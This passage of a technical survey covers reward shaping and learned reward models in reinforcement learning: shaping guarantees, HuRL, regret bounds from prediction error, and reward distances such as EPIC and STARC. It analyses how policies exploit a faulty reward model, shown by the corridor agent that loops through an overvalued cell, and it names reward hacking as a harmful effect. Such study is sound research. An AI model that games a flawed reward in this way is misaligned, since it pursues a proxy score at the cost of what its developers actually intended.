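Shaping can help even though the policy gradient depends on rewards only through the advantage, which shaping leaves unchanged according to the course notes *Reward Shaping*. It helps because a real agent has to estimate the advantage from noisy samples. If the potentials are the coin-flipping policy's values, for example, a move right from cell 0 earns a shaped reward of 0.9 × 0.336 − 0.275, or 0.027, which is the advantage of that move. The agent sees this advantage after one step, whereas without shaping it would have to average many long episodes to estimate it.

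A perfect copy of the corridor's reward would be useless as a potential, since it is 0 in cells 0 to 3 and the potential of cell 4 has to be 0 anyway. A useful potential has to carry information about future rewards, so a learned one is usually closer to a value function than to a reward model. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's current estimate of its value function as the potential. It proves convergence for problems small enough to store in a table, and reports faster training on Atari games. *APF+* (2025) describes a network that learns potentials for high-dimensional games from data gathered during training, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that interprets images and text to improve the potential as training goes on.

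### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem covers which policy is best, not how long an agent takes to find it. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) tested shaping with random potentials in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. The agent lost 1 per step and earned 100 at the exit. In one version, each state it entered got a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another, the potential was random between 0 and the distance to the exit, which tended to reward moving away from the exit. Over 100 repetitions, agents in both versions learned the 41-step route but took longer than agents without shaping. The maze was small enough for the agent to keep a separate value for every state and action, so the result is weaker evidence about large neural networks.

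Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, when the potential is fixed, a table-based Q-learning agent with shaping makes the same choices as an unshaped agent whose initial values are the potentials, as long as both choose actions by comparing values rather than by their absolute size. A wrong potential therefore delays learning as a bad initial guess would, until experience corrects it.

Even adding a constant to every potential can affect learning speed. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces this to the interaction between potentials, initial values and the task's own rewards. If an agent with γ = 0.9 moves from a potential of 0.90 to a better one of 0.95, its shaping reward is 0.9 × 0.95 − 0.90, or −0.045, so it is penalized for a good move. If the designer subtracts 1 from both potentials, the same move earns +0.055. The best policy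 is the same in both cases, but an agent whose initial values are all zero would abandon the good move after one try with the original potentials and repeat it with the lowered ones.

Shaping has a weaker guarantee for teams of agents. Devlin and Kudenko show that it preserves a team's Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy, but it can affect which equilibrium the agents reach. In a two-agent coordination game, agents without shaping learned the best joint policy less than 10 per cent of the time, and agents with random potentials learned it more often. The random potentials contained no useful advice, but they changed how the agents explored.

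A potential that changes during training needs more careful bookkeeping. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the cancellation still works if each potential is the one that applied when the agent arrived in the state:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t′ are the arrival times in s and s′. Suppose the agent enters cell 2 when its potential is 0.25, and developers then update the model, which lowers the potential to 0.05. The code should still subtract 0.25 when the agent leaves. If it subtracts the new 0.05 instead, the visit earns 0.225 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.18, even though the agent has made no progress.

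This can happen when an algorithm stores old transitions and trains on them again. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of recomputing their rewards. If the code updates the potential of the state the agent entered but keeps the old potential of the state it left, the shaping rewards no longer cancel. If it recomputes both potentials with the current model, the rewards cancel for that version of the model, but the learning problem changes slightly after every update. He also warns that if the potential depends on the learner's own networks, the theorem holds only for an enlarged problem whose state includes those networks. The shaping rewards still cancel along any single episode if the code keeps the right potentials. The theorem doesn't address how well an algorithm learns when its targets keep changing, which remains an open question.

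Truncation causes another leak. Training code often stops an episode after a fixed number of steps even though the task isn't over. If the code ignores everything after the cutoff, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains, and the agent benefits from being in a high-potential state when time runs out. With a cutoff after 10 moves, an agent waiting around cell 2 gets an extra 0.349 times that cell's potential. The faulty potential of 0.25 would add only 0.087, but a potential above about 2.1 would make waiting better than reaching the goal. Adding an estimate of the later shaped rewards at the cutoff fixes this, because that estimate includes −Φ(s_T).

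Normalisation, the rescaling of rewards to keep training stable, can also undo the guarantee. Dividing every reward by one fixed number preserves it, but subtracting the average reward from every step can break it, because this adds the same constant to each step's reward. Suppose cells 0 to 3 all have a potential of 1.5. Each ordinary step then earns −0.15, and the last step earns 1 − 1.5, or −0.5. The coin-flipping agent needs 20 moves on average to reach the goal, so its average reward per step is about −0.17. After the code subtracts that average, an ordinary step earns about 0.02 and the last step earns about −0.33, so the best policy is now to keep moving and never reach the goal.

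### Shortening the horizon

An agent with potential-based shaping still has to plan as far ahead as it would without it. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this wastes a good potential. If the potentials were the exact values of the best policy, the agent could simply choose the best next step, but a standard algorithm doesn't know that it can stop looking ahead. Their method, HuRL, changes both the reward and the discount factor:

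r̃ = r + (1 − λ)γh(s′) and γ̃ = λγ

The heuristic h is a guess at the best return available from a state, and λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the agent faces the original task, while at λ = 0 it optimizes only the next reward and the heuristic's value for the next state. Training starts with a lower λ and raises it towards 1, gradually reducing the heuristic's influence.

The corridor shows that a rough guess can be enough. If h is the value of the coin-flipping policy, its values are far too low, but they rise towards the goal, so the agent moves right in every cell even at λ = 0.

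Errors in individual states, however, can change the agent's behavior, depending on their direction. If λ = 0.5 and the heuristic for cell 2 is 1.5 instead of the correct 0.9, going back to cell 2 from cell 3 looks slightly better than finishing, and the agent moves between the two cells forever. Setting the heuristic for cell 2 to 0 is a larger error, but the agent still goes straight to the goal.

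Cheng and colleagues explain the difference with a bound on the loss that comes from solving the altered task instead of the original:

loss ≤ (1 − λ)γ × (U + O)

U adds up how far the heuristic falls short of the true best values in the states the best policy visits. O adds up how far it exceeds the best values of the altered task in the states the trained policy visits. An underestimate therefore does no harm in a state the best policy doesn't visit, but an overestimate in any state can do harm because it may draw the trained policy there. Nobody knows in advance which states the trained policy will visit.

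A heuristic that never overestimates is safer for this reason, but ensuring that O is never positive requires a stricter condition. In every state, at least one action must satisfy r + γh(s′) ≥ h(s), so that the agent can always obtain at least the return that the heuristic predicts. Any policy's exact values meet this condition, however bad the policy is. Underestimates on the best route can still turn the agent away from it. At λ = 0, for example, a heuristic of 0 for cell 2 would make the corridor agent turn back at cell 1. Search algorithms such as A* instead need a heuristic that never underestimates the achievable return.

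In simulated robot control, Cheng and colleagues compared HuRL with the standard soft actor-critic algorithm, both alone and with potential-based shaping, using 30 runs per setting. On a reaching task with a sparse reward and a hand-written heuristic based on distance to the goal, HuRL learned quickly while both alternatives struggled. On four tasks with dense rewards, the researchers trained a network to predict returns from recorded behaviour and used it as the heuristic. HuRL again learned faster, though the gain was minor for the running robot HalfCheetah, and HuRL may have settled on a worse policy in a swimming task.

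Potential-based shaping did worse than no shaping. Cheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the changed scale of the rewards, to which soft actor-critic is very sensitive. They had tuned soft actor-critic's learning rates and discount factor before adding shaping, and then tuned HuRL's schedule for λ, so potential-based shaping might have done better with its own tuning.

### Learning how much to trust the prediction

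HuRL reduces the heuristic's influence on a schedule, whether or not the heuristic is good. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the true reward to learn how much influence a shaping reward should have. The policy trains on r + z(s, a)·f(s, a), where r is the true reward, f is a given shaping reward, and z is a learned weight that can vary by state and action and can be negative. A second training loop adjusts z to increase the true return of the resulting policy. In one version, the algorithm calculates how a small change in z would have altered the last policy update, and how that would have affected the true return.

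The main test was cartpole, in which an agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps and gets a true reward of −1 if the pole falls. When the agent had two possible pushes, a standard algorithm levelled off at about 170 steps. Adding a shaping reward for pushing in the direction that straightens the pole raised this to nearly 200, with or without learned weights.

Next, the researchers reversed the shaping reward so that it penalised the agent for straightening the pole. Agents that added this penalty directly or converted it into a changing potential performed poorly throughout training. The learned weights turned negative, turning the penalty into a bonus. In the version with continuously variable pushes, two of the three variants of the weight-learning method recovered to about 180 steps and the third reached 130. When the researchers trained a new policy but kept the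 learned weights, training was faster and the final policies were better than those of the standard algorithm without shaping.

With random shaping rewards between −1 and 1, the learned weights still did better than the alternatives, but the best results were about 170 steps with continuous pushes and 150 with two possible pushes. In a simulated hopping task, where the shaping reward favoured weak motor forces, two of the variants first reduced the force, then increased it again once weak forces proved unhelpful.

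All of this requires the true reward during policy training, so it can't help a robot that has only a camera and a reward model. The true reward also has to arrive often enough to train the weights. In cartpole, an untrained agent drops the pole often, which provides plenty of information, but an agent that almost never reaches its goal would learn little about which predictions to trust.

A simpler version with one learned weight for all states learned better and faster than the full method when the shaping was entirely helpful or entirely harmful. It lost that advantage when Hu and colleagues made the shaping helpful for a pole leaning right and harmful for a pole leaning left. A reward model is more likely to resemble this mixed case, because it is usually accurate in some states and wrong in others. The corridor model, for example, is wrong only about cell 2, and reducing its influence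 everywhere would also reduce the effect of its correct prediction for the goal.

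## From prediction error to lost return

The faulty corridor model mispredicts the reward of one cell by 0.25, and a policy trained on it can lose all the true return. To judge other models before training on them, developers need to know how the true return a policy can lose depends on the size of the prediction errors. The results below concern the riskiest arrangement, in which the prediction replaces the true reward, and most assume that training finds the best policy under the model.

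### When the model is nearly right everywhere

Suppose the prediction is never wrong by more than ε, for any state and action. A policy's predicted return Ĵ(π) can then differ from its true return J(π) by at most ε on the first step, γε on the second, and so on:

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

Let π* be the policy that is truly best and π̂ the policy that is best under the model. The regret of π̂ splits into three parts:

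J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The first bracket is how much the model undervalues the best policy, which is at most ε/(1 − γ). The middle bracket cannot be positive, because no policy has a higher predicted return than π̂. The last bracket is how much the model overvalues π̂, which is also at most ε/(1 − γ). The regret is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

For the faulty corridor model, the three brackets are −0.225, −0.230 and 1.184, which add up to the full 0.729. The model overvalues the quickest route because that route passes through cell 2 once, but it overvalues the loop far more.

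With γ = 0.9 the bound on regret is 20ε. The best possible return is 0.729, so the bound rules out a total loss only if ε is below about 0.036. This limit is much lower than the 0.19 that an error at cell 2 alone must exceed before looping becomes the best policy under the model, because the bound also covers errors in several places at once. Suppose a model underpredicts the reward for every move of the quickest route by 0.055 and overpredicts the reward for walking into the wall at cell 0 by the same amount. The quickest route then has a predicted return of 0.540 and walking into the wall forever has one of 0.550, so the best policy under the model loses as much return as it would with an error of 0.25 at cell 2.

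The bound grows quickly with the horizon, and at γ = 0.99 it is 200ε. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) shows that training on short predicted sequences limits this growth for world models that represent an environment as a network, for example of agents and tools. For plans of H steps, the reward model contributes 2ε(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ) to the paper's regret bound, which is about 30ε with 16 steps and γ = 0.99. But an agent that looks only 16 steps ahead usually needs a value function to estimate later rewards, and if that function learns from predicted rewards, it can reintroduce the reward model's errors.

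### Why a low average error is not enough

Developers can seldom find ε, because they can't check a network on every image a robot's camera might record. Instead, they measure its average error on recordings held back from training. Suppose that 1 per cent of the recorded corridor moves enter cell 2, and that the model is off by 0.25 on these moves and right about all others. The mean squared error is then 0.01 × 0.25² = 0.000625. Its square root is 0.025, one fortieth of the reward for reaching the goal, and most developers would accept such a model.

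An average error limits the largest error only if every input has a known minimum share of the data. If that share is p, no error can exceed √(mean squared error / p). With a mean squared error of 0.000625, the limit is 0.25 when p is 1 per cent. For an input that makes up one millionth of the data, the limit is 25, and for an input that never occurs there is no limit.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a test set can only establish that a learned reward is accurate on the distribution of the test data, and optimising a policy changes that distribution. Holding back more recordings of the same kind therefore does not help. A useful bound on lost return has to account for the reward model's errors in the situations the trained policy encounters.

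The visitation distribution d(x) of a policy is the share of its discounted steps that it spends on input x. An input met at step t counts (1 − γ)γᵗ, so that all the shares add up to 1. The error in a policy's predicted return is exactly its average prediction error under this distribution, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). Three steps lead from there to the test error:

1. The size of the average error is at most the square root of the average squared error, so |Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ √(average squared error under d) / (1 − γ).
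2. Let C be the largest ratio, over all inputs, between the policy's share d(x) and the input's share of the training data. The average squared error under d is then at most C times the mean squared error on the data.
3. Together these give |Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ √(C × mean squared error) / (1 − γ).

In the corridor, the looping policy enters cell 2 on its second move and on every second move after that. This makes up γ/(1 + γ), or 47 per cent, of its discounted steps. The quickest route enters cell 2 once, which makes up 9 per cent. If the data cover the other cells well enough for cell 2 to have the highest ratio, the figures are:

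| | Quickest route | Looping policy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of discounted steps that enter cell 2 | 9% | 47% |
| Ratio to the 1% in the data (C) | 9 | 47 |
| Bound on the error in predicted return | 0.75 | 1.72 |
| Actual error in predicted return | 0.225 | 1.184 |

A developer who ignored the change of distribution would set C to 1 and expect an error of at most 0.25 in any policy's return. The actual error for the looping policy is nearly five times that. On the looping policy's own moves, the same model's mean squared error is 0.0296, 47 times the original figure.

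C depends on a policy that does not yet exist when the developer tests the model. Splitting the regret into three brackets suggests a partial solution to this problem, because the outer brackets involve different policies. Undervaluation matters only for the best policy, whose states good demonstrations may cover well. Overvaluation matters for whatever policy training produces, and training selects policies for high predicted return.

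*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) makes this asymmetry precise for single-step decisions, such as choosing one answer to a prompt. It measures how well the data cover a policy with a coverage coefficient, the average of 1/(probability that the data-collecting policy would have made the same choice). If that probability is 1 per cent for every prompt, the coefficient is 100. For a greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest predicted reward, the regret guarantee depends on the largest coefficient among all policies the fitted model could plausibly recommend. For a pessimistic policy, which ranks actions by a cautious estimate of their reward, it depends only on the best policy's coefficient. However, pessimism is harder to implement, according to the paper.

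A ratio taken over single inputs can be too pessimistic, because a network generalises. Suppose the true reward and the model are both weighted sums of the same d known features. An error in the weights then shows up on every input that has the relevant features, including inputs outside the data. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) defines coverage for this case by how well the data cover the directions of the feature space. With well-chosen data, the squared error on any input is at most of the order of d times the average squared error, even if there are millions of possible inputs. Deep networks have no such list of features, and a weighted sum of a few smooth features could not produce the corridor model's isolated error at cell 2.

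Developers can also collect reward data to cover whatever parts of the environment a later policy might use. In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, Kong and Yang (2023) first let an agent explore without any reward so that it reaches those parts. Their algorithm then chooses which of the recorded steps a teacher should label. At each stage, it compares all the reward functions that roughly agree on the steps already labelled and selects the step on which they disagree most. In the corridor, if two candidate functions agreed everywhere except at cell 2, the teacher would next label an entry into cell 2.

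Kong and Yang prove that this produces a nearly optimal policy with high probability, and that the number of labels needed does not grow as the target regret shrinks. The label count stays constant on the condition that rewards are 0 or 1 and the teacher's answers are right more often than wrong by a fixed margin. Once the estimate for a step is within that margin, rounding it gives the exact reward and removes the error entirely. A continuous reward, such as a distance, can't be recovered this way. The method is meant for human teachers, but a slow formula or simulator could provide the answers instead.

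### When the situations are predicted too

An agent that practises inside a world model also suffers when the world model predicts the wrong next state. Timor and colleagues give this error and the reward model's error separate terms in one bound. Let ε_rew be the largest error of the reward model and ε_dyn the largest error of the predicted next state, measured as a distance. For any policy that is not too jumpy, they prove:

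|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ ε_rew/(1 − γ) + ε_dyn × γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))]

L_f, L_r and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the true dynamics, the true reward and the policy. Each limits how much the function's output can change for a given change in its input. If L_r is 2, for example, two situations 0.1 apart can differ in reward by at most 0.2.

The proof compares two runs of the same policy from the same starting state, one in the real environment and one in the world model. At each step, the true reward in the real run differs from the predicted reward in the imagined run for two reasons. The runs have drifted into different states, so even the exact formula would give them different rewards, and the reward model adds its own error in the imagined state. The reward model's errors add up exactly as in the simple bound. The drift grows from step to step because each new prediction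 starts from a state that is already slightly wrong and the policy reacts to that wrong state.

With γ = 0.9, L_f = 0.5, L_π = 0.5 and L_r = 1, the coefficient is 10 for the reward error and about 42 for the dynamics error. The lemma covers only deterministic environments where γL_f(1 + L_π) is below 1, which keeps the drift from growing too fast. Raising L_f to 1 in this example violates that condition, and Timor and colleagues leave that case open.

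They tested the inequality on 525 artificial configurations for which they could calculate every constant. In 375 of these, the next state was a linear function of the current state and action, and the reward was quadratic. The bound held in all 525, as expected for a proven result. The median ratio of the bound to the actual error was about 65 overall, about 29 for the linear-quadratic problems and 286 for the rest. Developers can't correct for this by dividing the bound by 65, because in some configurations the actual error was more than 99.9 per cent of the bound.

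The looseness matters in practice when someone uses the constants to make a decision. Timor and colleagues use the lemma to derive how to divide a fixed budget between samples of the dynamics and samples of the reward. On 30 linear-quadratic problems, the division calculated from worst-case constants had about 2,000 times as many dynamics samples per reward sample as the best division. On other test problems, where they measured how strongly the policy's value responded to each kind of error, the prediction came within a few per cent.

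The separate terms are still useful for deciding which model to improve. In one synthetic control problem, ten times as much data cut the reward model's mean squared error by a factor of about 9, but the dynamics model's by only about 1.3. Timor and colleagues say this fits with the reward being a single number while the next state has many dimensions. The true dynamics and reward were small random networks of the same design as the networks that learned them, so the exact rates may not carry over to other tasks.

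Lemma 1 assumes that a true reward exists for every state the world model might imagine. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) shows what happens when some imagined states have no true reward. Its example is a simple video game called Shooter, in which a ship at the bottom of the screen fires at three targets. Each shot gives a reward of -1, a hit in the middle of a target gives 20, and any other hit gives 10. The explosions on the screen show which kind of hit it was.

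One of his dynamics models predicts each pixel of the next frame from a small patch around it. The patch is too small to include everything that determines an explosion's shape, so the model predicts explosions that never occur in the real game. No recording contains such a frame, and the game's rules don't define a reward for it. A reward function could therefore give it any value and still be perfectly accurate on every frame the real game can produce. For planning, the best value is 20 if the shot would really have hit the middle.

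The usual error bounds treat every wrongly predicted state as a complete loss. Talvitie instead runs the game and the dynamics model side by side with the same actions, and compares the rewards at each step. With s_t as the real state, z_t as the model's state and a_t as the action, the error in the predicted value of an action sequence is at most

Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ · E|R(s_t, a_t) − R̂(z_t, a_t)|

He calls this the hallucinated reward error. It can be small even when every predicted frame is wrong, as long as the predicted rewards are right. He proves that it is never larger than a standard bound that adds the reward error on real states to the error of the dynamics. The proof requires a deterministic environment and action sequences that don't react to the state, such as the random sequences his planner uses to evaluate each move.

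The result also suggests training the reward model on imagined frames paired with real rewards. Talvitie compared a reward model trained this way with one trained on real frames, and with a hand-written reward function that checks for explosions exactly as the rules define them. With the small patch, planning with the hand-written function failed, even when he used a method that trains the dynamics model to recover from its own mistakes. Planning did poorly with the reward model trained on real frames, but with the one trained on imagined frames it did nearly as well as planning with a perfect copy of the game. Each result is an average over 50 trials.

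Here, unusually, a fitted copy is better than the exact formula. The formula depends on particular arrangements of pixels, which a flawed dynamics model rarely reproduces, whereas a fitted model may respond to a near match. Even when the patch was large enough for perfect prediction, the fitted reward models did better than the hand-written function under the method that trains on the model's own mistakes. Talvitie calls it a coincidence that a model trained only on real frames generalises helpfully. Shooter is also a very small game, and his reward model had features that could represent the true reward exactly.

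### Differences that do not matter

Some differences between the predicted and true reward are harmless, although so far they have all counted as errors. If a model predicts exactly twice the true reward, its prediction for reaching the corridor's goal is wrong by 1, but every policy's return doubles and the best policy stays the same. Potential-based shaping can likewise change the reward of every step without changing the best policy. Small differences can also be harmful. Skalse and colleagues point out that multiplying a reward by a tiny positive number or by a tiny negative number gives two almost equal rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders.

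*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines a distance that is unaffected by scale and shaping, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Computing it takes two steps.

The first step removes any shaping. For each transition from s to s′ it computes

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the states S and S′ and the action A are independent random draws. If shaping has lowered every reward for leaving s by a potential Φ(s), the term −R(s, A, S′) adds the same amount back. The other two terms do this for s′ and for the overall level.

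An example with two states, x and y, shows the cancellation. The true reward is 0 everywhere, and shaping it with Φ(x) = 1, Φ(y) = 0 and γ = 0.9 gives a reward of 0.9 for moving from y to x. If both states are drawn with equal probability, the three correction terms are −0.495, −0.45 and +0.045. Adding them to 0.9 gives 0, the original reward.

The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two processed rewards over a sample of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), is 0 for rewards that differ only by scale and shaping, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards, and 1 for exact opposites.

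Gleave and colleagues prove that the best policy for one reward has regret of at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ) under the other. Here D is the EPIC distance between the rewards, and ‖R‖ measures the size of the true rewards. K is the largest ratio, over all transitions and time steps, of how often either reward's best policy makes a transition to how often the sample contains it. K plays the same role as C in the corridor, so EPIC removes the problem of scale, but the bound can still be large if the sample rarely contains transitions that the best policies make.

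In PointMaze, their main experiment, a point has to move around a wall to a goal. The researchers fitted several reward models, always with the exact reward as the source of the labels, and then trained new policies on each model with nine random seeds. They fitted one model by regression on the reward of each step, another to artificial preferences between clips of behaviour, and two more to demonstrations, using adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. They also wrote a deliberately faulty reward, Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

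| Reward used in training | EPIC distance, random behaviour | EPIC distance, random and expert behaviour mixed | True return of the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Regression on step rewards | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Preferences between clips | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Demonstrations, model sees the state | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Demonstrations, model sees state and action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
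| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The regressed model and the preference model both came close to the true reward, and policies trained on them were near-expert. The same was true in a second maze with the wall in a different place, though neither model had been trained on data from it. This is good evidence that fitting a known reward can work when the task is simple and the data cover it.

Mirage reproduces the corridor's problem in a maze. Random behaviour seldom reaches the remote spot, so on that data Mirage appeared closer to the true reward than the regressed model did. On expert behaviour alone, its distance from the true reward was almost zero. Yet the policy trained on Mirage performed about as badly as the worst in the table. Only the mix of expert and random behaviour revealed the fault, because the expert gets around the wall and the random moves then stray from the direct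 path.

The reward models learned from demonstrations also show that the effect of a model's errors depends on which transitions a policy visits. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a policy alongside the reward model, and these policies reached returns of −5.4 and −5.1. New policies trained from scratch on the finished reward models failed. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the models were reasonable on the transitions the original policies made but wrong on those an untrained policy makes.

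EPIC can miss reward errors that matter in tasks that end. It ignores any constant added to every reward, which is harmless if a task goes on forever, but in the corridor an extra 0.2 per step changes the best policy. For a model with this error, an EPIC distance computed only on steps up to the end would be 0, because the sample would leave out the steps after the end, on which the agent earns nothing.

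Another weakness is that the random draws of S and S′ pair unrelated states, so EPIC relies on a learned model's scores for impossible transitions, such as a robot teleporting across the room. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, found that this can make the comparison unreliable. In a task where an agent dodges bouncing balls, a regressed model had an EPIC distance of 0.69 from the true reward, but policies trained on it did as well as those trained on the exact reward with shaping. In a task with a simulated robot arm, EPIC placed a preference model slightly closer to the true reward than a regressed one, although policies trained on the preference model returned 33 and those trained on the regressed model returned 82.

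An alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws the next states from a model of the environment, so nearly all the transitions are possible. Under DARD, the regressed model's distance in the balls task fell to 0.03. DARD also ranked the two models in the arm task correctly. It works badly when nearby transitions all have almost the same reward, because noise in the reward model is then larger than the real differences. This happens, for example, when the reward is a smooth distance to a goal and the time steps are short. In the arm task, policies trained on the preference model were poor even when its labels were exact, which is also a reason for caution about PointMaze.

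DARD has no regret bound, and EPIC's bound applies only to policies that are optimal for one of the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues introduced a family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), to solve both problems. A STARC distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret for any pair of policies. A small distance therefore guarantees that optimising the model is safe even if training stops early, and a large one means that some way of optimising it does substantial harm. Gleave and colleagues had argued that no distance could give a lower bound for every environment, because all policies are equally good in an environment where actions have no effect. STARC avoids this objection by fixing the environment in advance. It also ignores how a reward function distributes the same expected reward over an action's random outcomes, which is another harmless difference.

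One version replaces each reward with the action's advantage under some fixed policy, which is R + γV(s′) − V(s) averaged over possible next states, where V is the policy's value function under that reward. It then scales the two sets of advantages to the same size and measures the distance between them.

With the coin-flipping policy, the true advantages of moving right in cells 0 to 3 are 0.027, 0.089, 0.169 and 0.288. Under the faulty model they are 0.061, 0.198, 0.101 and 0.026, so the advantage of finishing from cell 3 has almost vanished. After scaling, the distance between the two sets is 0.96, where 0 means equivalent and 2 means opposite. This distance gives every cell the same weight, so the mistake shows up in it even though the mean squared error was only 0.000625. But to calculate the distance, a developer needs the exact reward and the model's prediction for every possible move,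 as well as the rules by which the environment changes.

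## Which errors slow, spare or help learning

A regret bound compares the best policy under the true reward with the best policy under the reward model, but training rarely reaches either. Training changes the policy in small steps, each based on a limited sample of behaviour, and developers stop when progress slows or the budget runs out. Two reward models with the same best policy can therefore produce very different policies after the same amount of training. Some wrong rewards lead to a good policy sooner than the true reward would.

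### Noise averages out and bias does not

Suppose a faulty sensor adds or subtracts 0.25 at random whenever the corridor agent enters cell 2. Each reading is off by as much as the faulty corridor model, which always adds 0.25. But the sensor's average error is typically about 0.025 over 100 visits and about 0.0025 over 10,000, while the model's stays at 0.25.

Timor and colleagues prove a general version of this for REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method that weights each action by the return that followed it. Let g be the exact policy gradient under the true reward, and ĝ an estimate from K independent episodes of H steps. If every reward carries independent noise with mean zero and variance σ², then

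E[ĝ] = g and Var[ĝ] ≤ Var[ĝ without noise] + σ²HW²/(K(1 − γ)²)

Here W² measures how much a single action can change the policy's weights. The estimate is right on average, and doubling the number of episodes halves the bound on the added variance.

Developers can use the same formula to choose between accurate rewards and cheap ones. If the rewards for one episode cost c and have noise variance σ²(c), a fixed budget buys a number of episodes proportional to 1/c, so the bound on the added variance is proportional to c × σ²(c). The most accurate rewards are the best buy if doubling the price always cuts the noise variance by more than half, and the cheapest are the best buy if doubling it always cuts the variance by less than half.

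Bias behaves differently. Suppose the reward is r(s, a) + b(s, a), where b is a fixed error, and let B be the average discounted total of b that the policy collects. The new estimate g̃ then satisfies

E[g̃] = g + ∇B and E‖g̃ − g‖² = Var[one episode's estimate]/K + ‖∇B‖²

More episodes shrink the first term of the squared error but not the second. The vector ∇B points in the direction that would make the policy collect more of the error. If b is the same at every step of a fixed-length episode, all policies collect the same amount, so ∇B is zero and the error does no harm. In the corridor, the agent can collect more of the error by entering cell 2 more often, so ∇B pushes the policy towards the loop.

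A fitted network's errors are mostly bias. Once training ends, the network is a fixed function, so the same image gets the same wrong score on every visit, and similar images usually get similar errors. Random noise in the labels can also become bias. If the training data had only a few labels for some situation and they happened to be too high, the network's prediction may stay too high until someone retrains it.

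### Where the probability goes

Some biased rewards are nevertheless harmless. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out which ones matter when a language model is trained on rewards for complete answers. The model gives each possible answer y a number called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. In their analysis, the logit is the inner product of a feature vector φ(y) with the policy's weights, and training changes it at the rate

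d/dt logit(y) = π(y)·A(y)·‖φ(y)‖² + Σ_z≠y π(z)·A(z)·⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

The advantage A(y) is the answer's predicted reward minus the policy's current average. The first term is the answer's own contribution, and the sum is the spillover from answers with related features. If the feature vectors are orthonormal (length 1 and no overlap), the spillover disappears and the rate is π(y)·A(y). A good answer that the policy rarely gives therefore has little influence on training.

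Shang and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a best answer that earns 1, a mediocre answer that earns 0.8 and other answers that earn −1. Suppose the policy starts with a probability of 1 per cent for the best answer, 20 per cent for the mediocre one and 1 per cent for each of 79 bad ones. Its average reward is then −0.62. The last column shows what happens if a faulty reward model scores the mediocre answer at −1:

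| Answer | Probability | Advantage under true reward | Logit growth under true reward | Logit growth under faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 1.62 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| Mediocre | 0.20 | 1.42 | 0.284 | −0.004 |
| Each bad answer | 0.01 | −0.38 | −0.004 | −0.0002 |

Under the true reward, the mediocre answer's logit grows almost 18 times as fast as the best answer's, and the best answer loses probability at first. Once the mediocre answer has nearly all the probability, the average reward is close to 0.8, so the best answer's advantage is only about 0.2. If the best answer's probability has fallen to 0.1 per cent by then, its logit grows at about 0.0002, about one-eightieth of its initial rate. Under the faulty reward, the best answer gains probability from the start.

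Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long. As the best answer's starting probability p approaches zero, the time needed under the true reward grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13), while the time needed under the faulty reward grows no faster than 1/p. The guaranteed ratio between the two times grows slowly. Ignoring unknown constants, it is only about 2.9 when p is one in a million, though the actual slowdown may be larger.

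They sort wrong rewards by their effect on the growth of the true reward:

| Wrong reward | Effect |
|---|---|
| A poor answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful, because it can lead to reward hacking |
| A poor answer scores above the policy's starting average but below the best answer, and starts out more probable than the best answer | Harmful, because the policy can stall on it |
| An answer other than the best gets a wrong score below the policy's starting average | Usually benign, because the answer generally gains no probability |
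| An answer with a very low starting probability gets a wrong score | Benign, because it has little influence on training |
| A mediocre answer that starts out more probable than the best one gets a low score | Can be beneficial, because the policy avoids stalling on it |

The guarantee for improbable answers weakens quickly as training continues. With feature vectors of length at most 1, the highest starting probability it covers shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 for each additional unit of training time (roughly the step size multiplied by the number of steps). The guarantee therefore doesn't rule out a rare error becoming important under longer optimisation.

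The theory assumes a single prompt, a finite list of answers, logits that are linear in fixed features, exact gradients and very small training updates. The stalling theorem also assumes orthonormal features. If the best and mediocre answers have opposing features, the delay is longer and the policy may never reach the best answer. If their features are similar, the mediocre answer may not hinder learning. The theory doesn't cover rewards for separate steps within an answer.

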